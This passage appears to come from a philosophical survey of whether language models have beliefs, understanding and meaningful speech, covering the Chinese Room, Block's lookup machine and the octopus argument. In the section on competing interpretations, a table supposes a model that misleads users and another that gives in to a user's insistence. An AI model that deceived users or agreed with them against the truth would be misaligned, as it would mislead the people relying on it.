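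Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, because nobody has all the physical facts about a person. With a language model, researchers can record every weight and every number it computes. Chalmers therefore adds the project of working out an AI system's beliefs and goals from its computations and relevant facts about its environment. Ideally this would produce a running log of the system's thoughts. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will achieve it. But researchers would also need a theory of which computations amount to which beliefs, and Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete one.

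### The whole hog argument

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Their argument starts from everyday observations:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. If we ask it for the capital of France, it tells us that it is Paris.
2. Mental states are connected. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about that topic, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals.
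3. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever call their argument "an argument from evidence, not an argument from metaphysics". They claim that behaviour is evidence of understanding, not that it constitutes understanding, so they aren't troubled by imaginary machines, such as Block's lookup table, that behave like us without understanding. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't stop us from concluding that he is the murderer.

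We would hesitate, though, if we learned that Jones was on a film set. The gaming problem is a similar reason to hesitate about replies that a model could have learned to imitate.

The first premise therefore needs support. Cappelen and Dever argue that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and would put our accuracy at well over 99%. They note that hardly anyone believes a refrigerator can think, and that even ELIZA fooled people only briefly. A vice-president who unknowingly exchanged messages with ELIZA wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

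Our record of judging which things have minds consists mostly of easy cases, such as refrigerators. A system trained on an enormous amount of human conversation is more likely to fool us, because it may talk as if it had a mind without having one. Cappelen and Dever reply that we don't seem to judge by outward form, since we readily ascribe mental states to fictional creatures quite unlike us. But a writer can decide that a fictional creature has a mind, so these cases may not show how we judge real things.

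Philosophers also disagree about what we mean when we say that ChatGPT "answered" us. Stone and Stojnić point out that we say a medical test or a search "found" something without meaning that it has a mind. We may be using "answered" in the same way. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, develops a reading on which we are making believe when we treat chatbots as speakers. Cappelen and Dever reject both readings and take the statement literally.

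The argument works only if "answer" means the same thing in both premises. A pocket calculator answers "What is 7 × 8?" in a sense that requires no intentions. If answering is instead something a speaker does on purpose, it does require intentions, but a sceptic will deny that ChatGPT answers questions in that sense. The sceptic can also use the second premise to argue that a model, having no intentions, only appears to answer questions.

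Cappelen and Dever also consider someone who accepts that the model Claude answered a question about Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They reply that we constantly infer knowledge from correct answers, as teachers do with tests, and that refusing to do so only for models is special pleading. This reply is persuasive when a model succeeds broadly and reliably, but less so for a single answer. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested often defined a concept correctly and then failed to apply it, so their correct definitions showed less knowledge than the same definitions from a student might.

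Each link also gives only good evidence, not proof, so uncertainty adds up along the chain. Suppose we are 90% sure that the model answers questions in the rich sense, and that each step from answering to action, then to intentions, then to goals is 90% reliable. On this basis, we should be about 66% sure that it has goals (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Direct evidence can raise that figure. If an agent spends hours finding ways round obstacles to the same result, we have a reason to ascribe a goal to it, and that reason doesn't depend on the earlier links.

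Even then, the conclusion that ChatGPT is "on par with humans" is stronger than the premises support. They give us reason to think that it has some beliefs and goals, but not that these are as numerous, stable or varied as ours. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that a model's mind could be very unlike a human one.

### Two more cautious positions

Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. Inflationists think that at least some ascriptions of mental states to language models are right, and modest inflationists limit which ones. On this view, our ordinary practice gives us a reason to ascribe states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire, though other evidence may defeat that reason. Ascribing consciousness requires much more caution. A model's belief also doesn't have to be just like a person's. We say that a dog believes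 its owner is at the door without supposing that its belief is like ours in every way.

This avoids inferring a complete human-like mind, but it needs a theory on which having a belief requires little. Behaviourists and interpretationists offer one. Representationalists, who hold that a belief is a particular kind of internal state, do not. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Schwitzgebel's estimate that representationalists are probably the majority among philosophers of mind. Understanding also requires little if it is an ability to handle new cases, but not if it requires experience of the things understood.

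In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue for the other cautious position, that ascribing mental states is justified when it helps us predict behaviour and achieve our goals. If we see someone running towards a bus stop and suppose that they want to catch the bus, we can predict that they will wave to the driver. Similarly, a user who thinks a chatbot has confused the two cups knows what to clarify next. For landing a rover on Mars, though, a physical model works better.

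van Dijk and colleagues hold that whether to ascribe understanding depends on this practical value, and not on whether mental states are actual properties of the system. They also accept that scientists may have reasons to avoid such ascriptions, for instance if they fit badly with what neuroscientists know about mental states in brains. So the view supports a way of talking, somewhat as Turing's polite convention did, and a sceptic could adopt it without changing their mind. Sailors can navigate perfectly well by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere around the Earth.

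Defenders of these views argue partly that we can only ever observe other people's behaviour from outside. This is too simple, because researchers have also found signs of awareness in the brain scans of some unresponsive patients.

### Chess programs and ELIZA

Thermometers fail Dennett's stricter condition, but chess programs seem to meet it. A human opponent does well to assume that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, whereas working through its code by hand would take far too long. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on many of these theories, fairly simple systems that produce no language also have beliefs.

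Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, more cautiously describes the things we talk to as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has these if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could then quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Dennett's condition gives a reason to exclude ELIZA, because ELIZA's few rules predict every reply exactly, so supposing that it is curious adds nothing and sometimes misleads us.

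That reply doesn't work for the chess program, and an interpretationist can accept that the program has beliefs. Those beliefs concern only the positions of pieces on a board, and the program may have none about its opponent or about what a game is. This is consistent, but it means that a system needs very little to count as having beliefs. Showing that a language model has beliefs in the same sense as a chess program shows much less than sceptics usually deny. The language model differs from the chess program in the range of subjects on which the interpretation keeps working, so any claim that the model understands has to rest largely on that range.

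### When several interpretations fit

Interpretationism is in trouble if incompatible interpretations fit a system equally well. Chalmers notes that theories based on how a system uses its internal states often leave its beliefs undetermined. Here are three interpretations of a model that answers the marble puzzle correctly:

| What it believes | What it wants | First answer | Answer when the user insists on the microwave |
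|---|---|---|---|
| The marble is on the table | To tell the truth | "On the table" | "No, on the table" |
| The marble is in the microwave | To mislead the user | "On the table" | "No, on the table" |
| The marble is on the table | To be agreeable | "On the table" | "You're right, the microwave" |

Pressure from the user distinguishes an agreeable model from a truthful one, but it doesn't rule out a would-be deceiver that tells the truth by accident because its own beliefs are false. We could explain every answer this way by supposing that the model is always wrong and always wants to mislead us. Davidson's assumption that speakers are mostly right rules this out, because an interpretation that makes a speaker wrong about nearly everything is a bad one, even if it fits the speaker's words.

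If this is only a rule for choosing a convenient interpretation, it doesn't show that the deceiver's beliefs are absent. Davidson could answer that there is no further fact to get right. Someone who can't believe that has a reason to prefer Lewis's approach, because how a model computes its answer might support one interpretation over the other.

The opposite problem arises when no interpretation fits the model's behaviour well. A model may answer a puzzle with "on the table", then switch to "in the microwave" when the tester moves a comma. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the possibility that a model's behaviour is "too disorganized and happenstance" for the model to have beliefs and desires, even if it has internal representations of the world.

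An interpretationist can reply that people's answers also shift with wording, and that a pattern can be real without being perfect. Some shifts also don't count against belief, such as those that follow when a model is told to talk like a teenager. That instruction gives it a new task, and we would expect a person to answer differently too. But if shifts with no relevant explanation are frequent enough, an interpretationist should say that the model has no settled belief about the marble, rather than that it has one that doesn't show in its answers. Behaviour can therefore refute the claim that a model has a belief as well as support it, and a model may have stable beliefs about arithmetic but none about riddles.

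### Whose beliefs are they?

Even if one interpretation does fit, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that the beliefs belong to the model. They describe a chatbot as playing a character outlined in its instructions and developed during the conversation. The same model can play characters with opposite opinions, and they argue that "it is role-play all the way down", with none of these characters being the model's true voice.

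Their best example is a guessing game. The user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. A person who had an object in mind from the start would name the same one each time.

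This shows that a natural interpretation can be wrong, but it doesn't refute interpretationism. Generating the reply again is itself a test of behaviour, and the interpretation that the chatbot had an object in mind fails that test. Shanahan and colleagues note that a system could avoid the problem by recording its choice in hidden notes, as a reasoning model can do in its written working. They are mainly describing models before post-training, and post-training gives a chatbot a much more stable default character.

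Keeling and Street argue that an interpretationist can ascribe the beliefs to the character. They compare a chatbot with a Dungeons & Dragons game in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next remark from her intolerance of bards, but he can predict it equally well from Roberta's beliefs about the Queen and Roberta's wish to keep the game going. He can also use Roberta's beliefs and wishes to predict what she says when she drops the role to discuss the rules. Adding minds for the two characters explains nothing that the players' minds don't already explain, so the Queen has no mind of her own.

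Keeling and Street say that nothing in a chatbot corresponds to Roberta. Different copies of a model, or even different models, may produce successive replies, and early evidence suggests that a post-trained model shows no recognisable psychology outside the chat format. Nor is the user inventing the character, as Chuck does in the film *Cast Away* when he befriends a volleyball called Wilson. A chatbot's next reply can show that someone wrongly predicted the character's opinions, but nothing the volleyball does could show that someone wrongly predicted Wilson's. Keeling and Street conclude that if interpretationism is true, the character itself plausibly has a mind. They don't try to prove interpretationism.

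Jonathan Birch disagrees, and calls the companion who seems to be present throughout a conversation an illusion. In a passage that Keeling and Street quote, he points out that a data centre in Vancouver may process one step of the conversation and one in Virginia the next, with only the text carrying over. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the conversation and not in any one machine. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn. Chalmers similarly concludes that we talk to virtual entities tied to particular conversation threads.

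The comparison with Wilson is weaker than it seems, because ELIZA's next reply can also prove a prediction wrong. The argument depends on whether a psychological description predicts a chatbot's replies better than any simpler one. It often does, but perhaps only because the model learned from text by people who had minds. Psychology also helps us predict what Chuck will do in the film, though the film has no beliefs. An interpretationist can answer that a film can't respond to a new question, and that a pattern's origin doesn't matter if the pattern continues to hold in new cases.

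The role-play objection counts more against belief than against understanding. If a user asks a model to play a toddler who thinks marbles stick to cups, the toddler says the marble is in the microwave, while the usual assistant says it is on the table. The two can't share a single belief about its location. But the model needs some grasp of the situation to work out either answer, and it uses the same weights for both. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the system playing the characters has beliefs of its own, but they say it has at least the combined capacities of all the characters.

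## Views on which it matters how the behaviour is produced

Behaviourists hold that two systems have the same beliefs if they would behave in the same way in every possible situation. Functionalists deny this because they define a mental state by its causal role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism, this role consists of the state's relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Behaviourists leave out the relations to other mental states.

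Functionalists and behaviourists agree that a mind doesn't have to be made of any particular material. A mousetrap can work with a spring or with glue, and a functionalist sees no reason why a belief couldn't exist in transistors as well as in neurons. But functionalists, unlike behaviourists, also care about the internal process that produces an answer. Suppose two systems answer every question about the marble in the same way. In one, an internal state changes whenever the marble moves, and the system uses it to work out whether the marble is hot and what would happen if someone tilted the table. In the other, each question triggers its own stored answer. A functionalist can say that only the first system believes the marble is on the table. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists accuse behaviourists of "liberalism", or ascribing minds to things that have none.

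### Block's conversation machine

Block describes a machine of the second kind in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He considers the proposal that intelligence, meaning having thought or reason at all rather than being clever, is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says.

The machine's programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might model these replies on Block's Aunt Bertha to give them a consistent character. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It can continue like this for the full hour, whatever the judge types.

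Block concludes that this machine has the capacity in question but only "the intelligence of a toaster". He therefore accepts psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it.

Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant until we learn the method. The machine's cleverness is also borrowed, but Block says it would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by cosmic accident, because its processing would be equally simple.

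Psychologism doesn't require intelligent beings to think as we do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on quite different principles. He thinks calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism. His argument rules out only one way of producing sensible replies.

### Can an impossible machine refute anything?

Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose a conversation is only 100 words long, less than a minute of speech, and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ strings would remain. Block's own figure for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

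A smaller version stores a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge types half of the 100 words, the tree needs about 10²⁰⁰ branches. Block suggests restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, but the tree would still need about 10¹⁴⁶ branches.

Block defends using such a machine against a criterion meant for real ones. He argues that the criterion is a claim about what intelligence is, so a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it. He adds that the machine may be physically possible, since matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, and the tapes could then fit into a space the size of a head. Even if physics does rule out the machine, he says, the obstacle has nothing to do with psychology.

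This reply counts against the constitutive claim, that understanding consists in the right behaviour. It weakens the evidential claim, that such behaviour is a good sign of understanding, much less. The size the machine would need even supports the evidential claim, because it means that a real system that converses well on many subjects can't be looking up whole conversations.

Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the criterion that a system must avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the added condition concerns how the system produces its replies. He also doubts that it would exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer might control a robot by calculating the motion of every particle in your body, and he thinks the computer would mimic your thoughts without having any of its own. This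 example is less persuasive, because the simulation would reproduce the causal relations among your brain states, and many functionalists would say that it thinks.

Another way to resist Block is to deny that the machine behaves like an intelligent being. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. One obvious difference is that the machine runs out of replies at the end of the hour. Block points out that people run out too, since no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. One can reply that a person has the capacity to go on and merely dies first, but Block thinks this again relies on facts about the mechanisms inside.

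### Why a language model is a different machine

A language model can't be a Block machine, because its weights are too small to store its training text, let alone every possible conversation. Nobody wrote its replies in advance either. If Block's machine makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block says that if a machine's makers instead equipped it to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own.

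Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, still recommend starting from the hypothesis that a model is a "Blockhead", as philosophers now call the machine, and looking for evidence against it. They have good reason to be cautious, because neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no principle to learn. They nevertheless conclude that language models are more than Blockheads.

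Block mentions a more realistic possibility, a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He thinks it might do as well as most people in a long test, since people misread questions, get bored and ramble. The models that gave stock answers to altered riddles behaved somewhat like this hybrid. But stored conversations and tricks don't explain well how a model could find a proof that nobody had found before, so a model may work like the hybrid on some tasks and differently on others.

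### The Chinese Room

Block allows that a better program could make a machine intelligent. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that no program could do so by itself. He was responding to some researchers' claim that programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the short stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could say that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention whether he did.

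Searle imagines doing the program's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the symbols are squiggles to him.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with rules for choosing which symbols to hand back.
4. The people outside call the first batch background knowledge, the second a story, the third questions and his symbols answers. He knows none of this.
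5. The rules become so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

Searle would still not understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the argument roughly like this:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, anything that runs the program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
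3. So running the right program is not enough.

The best-known objection is the systems reply. Searle in the room is like a computer's processor, which is only one part of the machine. The whole system, including the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, may understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". He argues that if he doesn't understand Chinese, the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him.

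That last step is doubtful. Jack Copeland, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that parts of our brains may solve equations that let us catch a ball, even if we couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole asks us to imagine questions in Chinese such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle or express his opinions. If anyone understands the conversation, it is presumably someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that no one understands it.

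But Searle also says that the systems reply begs the question, because its defenders' only reason for thinking that the system understands is that it produces the right answers. This complaint is fair, since showing that Searle's ignorance proves little about the system doesn't show that the system understands. Defenders of the reply need to say what in the system, apart from its answers, would amount to understanding.

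### A rulebook with a model inside it

Two more recent arguments try to do this by contrasting language models with the room. Robert Wright, in NonZero Newsletter's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* (2024), says that the room's manuals only convert one string of symbols into another, while a language model places words on a map of meaning. He illustrates this by plotting animals by deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), which puts the rattlesnake closer to the scorpion (a distance of about 3.2) than to the tiger (about 7.3). A real model uses thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to be close together.

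Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026), agree with Searle that his original Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. They think this is because its "primitive" rulebook has no internal model of how meanings in the language relate to one another. They argue that a language model has learned such relations and uses them according to context, so it can translate a poem it has never encountered.

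These are differences from the room as most readers picture it, but Searle allows "any formal program you like", so the rulebook could contain a language model. He could multiply and add the numbers himself with pencil and paper. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token, each token would take roughly 200 billion of these operations, or more than 6,000 years at one operation a second. He would have written down vectors of the kind that Wright describes, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "tiger".

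Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi also stress that a model draws at random among suitable continuations, so nobody fixes its replies in advance. This doesn't answer the Chinese room argument either, because Searle could roll dice to choose among suitable replies and still not understand Chinese.

The two arguments answer Searle only when combined with the systems reply, because on their own they just change his example. *Verbal parity*, an essay on LessWrong, recommends such a combination and credits David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson with the idea that a room with an internal model of the world would understand. The systems reply explains why Searle's ignorance doesn't matter, and the internal model gives the system something besides correct answers that could amount to understanding.

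Searle would still object. He imagines a version of his Chinese room in which he opens and closes water valves arranged like the nerve connections in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he finds it absurd that he and the pipes together might understand Chinese. He thinks brains understand because of their biological powers, and that a program copies only the pattern of their activity.

At this point the disagreement depends heavily on intuition. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. A calculation that takes thousands of years per word may mislead us in a similar way. This weakens Searle's case but doesn't prove that the system understands, so Wright goes too far in declaring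 the argument "dead".

### What a functionalist would look for

A functionalist needs a more exact requirement than "an internal model". A reasonable one is that the system has states that track what the words are about, combine with one another, support inferences and guide its answers. In the card version of the marble puzzle, where someone slides a card under the cup and carries both to the microwave, this comes to the following:

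| Requirement | What it means for the marble |
|---|---|
| Tracking | Some internal state changes when the story moves the marble, and stays the same when the story only changes its wording. |
| Combination | A state for "the marble is resting on the card" combines with one for "the card is now in the microwave". |
| Inference | Together they produce a state for "the marble is in the microwave", which leads to "it will get hot if someone turns the microwave on". |
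| Guidance | The model answers "in the microwave" because it is in that state, and would answer differently if the state were different. |

A system that stored a separate answer to each question would not combine its states or draw inferences from them, even if every answer were correct. A system that associated upturned cups with "on the table" would fail at tracking, because its state would depend on the cup and not on the card.

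Millière and Buckner explain that a representation has to carry information about something and affect what the system does. It must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally cause it too. We need a reason to say that the state means "fly" and is sometimes mistaken, rather than that it means "fly or bee" and is always right. Many philosophers look for that reason in what evolution or learning selected the state to do. So a functionalist may also need to know a model's training history.

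Millière and Buckner cite Herrmann and Levinstein's stricter conditions for beliefs, which require the states to be accurate, consistent with one another, used by the model, and readable in the same way across different subjects. The last condition would exclude a state that encodes the positions of marbles in familiar puzzles if the model has no corresponding state for keys in drawers. Researchers can test for states that meet these conditions by examining and altering a model's internal activity.

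Functionalists still have to decide how closely a system's states must match ours. If the match must be very close, only human brains will qualify, and Block's Martians will have no beliefs. If it can be very loose, a thermostat may qualify, because it has a state that tracks the temperature and controls the heating. The philosopher Georges Rey proposes an intermediate standard, a "modest mind" that perceives, reasons, makes decisions from its goals and its picture of the world, and translates sentences into its own internal representations. A model that passes the marble test meets part of this standard, though perhaps only for simple physical situations and not for jokes or grief.

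### Does understanding need consciousness?

Someone could accept all of this and still say that a system with the right states doesn't understand unless it is conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi quote, says that in normal usage understanding requires "some 'awareness'". Searle moved in the same direction. His 1980 paper concentrates on understanding and intentionality (being about something), but in 2010 he said its conclusion concerned "consciousness or intentionality".

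The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that casts doubt on the requirement that understanding involve conscious experience. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you correctly say 12, but your conscious experience was of hearing a question about 10 and 14. If conscious experience determined what you understood, you would have misunderstood the question, even though you processed it correctly in every other way. We also credit toddlers and dogs with understanding some words without first finding out what they experience.

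Functionalists can reply that understanding differs from the feeling of understanding. People sometimes feel they have grasped a proof and then find they can't use it, and a skilled driver handles a familiar junction with little conscious thought. If an objector defines understanding to include the feeling, language models may well lack it, but they could still be able to work out where the marble is.

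This reply is weaker when the subject is itself a matter of experience. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi say that she gains a new way of experiencing what she already understood. One could equally say that she hadn't fully understood the word "red" before. A sceptic therefore has a better case against a model's understanding of "red" or "pain" than against its understanding of "under".

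### Does understanding need a body?

Others argue that understanding needs a body. We know what hamburgers are partly because we have seen, made or eaten them, so perhaps a computer could understand the word "hamburger" if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms. This is the robot reply to the Chinese Room. Searle rejects it because the camera would only send him more symbols that he couldn't read. Functionalists who accept the systems reply needn't agree with him, since they care about how those signals affect the whole system.

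A functionalist can also deny that a body is necessary. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that people act as a model's senses, because the texts they write carry traces of what they have seen and done. Millière and Buckner conclude that having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, and that what matters is a learning history that selects states to represent it. Post-training that rewards factual accuracy may provide such a history, while a camera may not if the system learns nothing from what it records.

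But functionalism itself gives the objector some support. If a mental state's role includes its relations to the senses and to action, a person's belief that the marble is on the table has to help explain why they look there and reach for it. A text-only model has no state with that whole role, though it could have one that explains what it writes about the marble and what it advises someone else to do. Whether that is the same belief, a more limited one or no belief depends on how much of the human role we require. The answer may also change if the model is connected to a camera and a robot arm, and the state that produced the words "on the table" now sends the arm there.

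## Whether a model's sentences mean anything without a speaker's intention

A model that has only received text has never seen a marble or reached for one. Some linguists and philosophers conclude that its word "marble" isn't about marbles, and that "The marble is on the table" means nothing when the model produces it. The sentence means something in English, but if ants left a trail in the sand that happened to look like it, few people would say that the ants had used English. The dispute is over whether a model's output is a use of the English sentence or only looks like one.

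### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument for the sceptical answer comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

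O manages small talk because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. A accepts the reply, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help. This failure would expose the deception, but in Bender and Koller's story the bear eats A before she notices it.

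Their argument is roughly this:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (marks, sounds or bytes) and something outside language.
2. A language model's training text supplies only form.
3. Nothing can learn a relation from examples of only one side of it.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning from its training text.

Let E be the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) such as "Open the window!" and the speaker's wish that the listener open it. Understanding e means working out i. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their standing meanings in a language. The training text contains a vast number of expressions, but no intents or standing meanings.

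Bender and Koller connect this with what Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Grounding is the connection between words and the things they are about, and a learner has to get it from somewhere other than the dictionary. Not every word has to be grounded separately, since a learner who knows "horse" and "stripes" can pick up "zebra" from a definition.

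### Does text supply only form?

Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model never sees a program run, but is then asked to execute one. They admit that this test is unfair because the training data lack what the model would need, and say that this is the point.

But colleagues pointed out to them that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input (for instance, that add(2, 3) should return 5). Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such tests, provided its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. It isn't clear why the developers would need to do this. A model that has to predict the "5" in thousands of different tests will do better if it works out what each program does, and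 training rewards whatever improves its predictions.

In *Understanding AI*, Lyre (2024) argues against the octopus argument on the grounds that large amounts of ordinary text partly mirror the world. Such text doesn't show a model which objects the word "cup" refers to, but it gives the model more to learn from than arbitrary marks would.

The argument also implies that O's replies will eventually go wrong. In 2019, Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. One could reply that these models were trained on survival guides while O heard only chat, but Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference. Without meaning, they argue, O could keep replying sensibly only by memorising infinitely many replies, which no model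 does.

Researchers have built translation systems from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, either this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language. Good advice about bears leaves us with the same two options, and the octopus story doesn't help us choose between them.

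Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems that learn purely by predicting text. They allow that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations with a record of whether people understood each other. Many current chatbots accept pictures, and nearly all have had post-training, so the argument would need further work to apply to them.

### The intention argument

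Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer an argument that is meant to succeed even if a word can refer to something its user has never encountered:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

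Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to say that Sita's statement is false, because she meant the animal. They think the speaker's intentions also settle who wore whose glasses in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", and whether "tall" means tall for a five-year-old or tall for a person.

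Not every sentence is ambiguous like this, so they add a more general argument. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and the same ones could belong to countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. They argue that the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply, although Sita can't choose a meaning she has no reason to think her audience could recognise.

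These intentions needn't be conscious or sophisticated. On this account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention amounts to a thought containing the animal concept leading her to speak. A small child can have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that a language model can't mean anything by its sentences. Its tokens often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the club. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the model's vectors indicates that they stand for words. Its training rewards it only for predicting tokens, and chance affects which token comes next.

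The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. Later layers revise it to fit the context. Stone and Stojnić describe how training does this for "racket", by pushing its vectors one way near words like "tennis" and another way near words like "din". A trained model therefore has different internal states for the two senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that we could interpret any set of vectors in many ways, but we could say the same of the activity in Sita's brain. They need a further difference between her concepts and the model's vectors. The obvious candidate is that she, or people she learned from, have dealt with real bats, but relying on this difference brings back the grounding problem their argument was supposed to avoid.

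Their point about chance is better. Sita may choose among several wordings, but they all express the same belief. If the marble is on the table in one of a model's replies and in the microwave in the next, the model probably has no settled message to convey about where it is. But on many questions, nearly all of a model's possible replies give the same answer in different words, and in those cases the model is much more like Sita.

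### How meaningless text could inform us

If a chatbot's replies are meaningless, we need to explain why they seem meaningful and how people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers give the replies an "ersatz meaning" by treating them as if a competent English speaker had written them. We would do the same with the ants' trail, even if we knew how it came about.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about what "bat" means in this reply. But the reader can see that the reply is relevant and informative if "bat" means the animal, and obviously false if it means a cricket bat, so the reader chooses the animal and may learn something true.

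This explains how we interpret the replies, but not why the interpreted replies are so often true. Ants wouldn't keep producing correct answers about mammals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that people wrote the training text to say things about bats, and the model reproduces that text's patterns. But then the meaning of the training text helps explain the output, and we may wonder why the output doesn't inherit that meaning.

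### Reference through a community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that a language model's words may refer. Their example is a student, Luke, who had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he read that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The claim is false, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke repeats the claim in a text message. Although he has no other information about Peano, his message is a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel.

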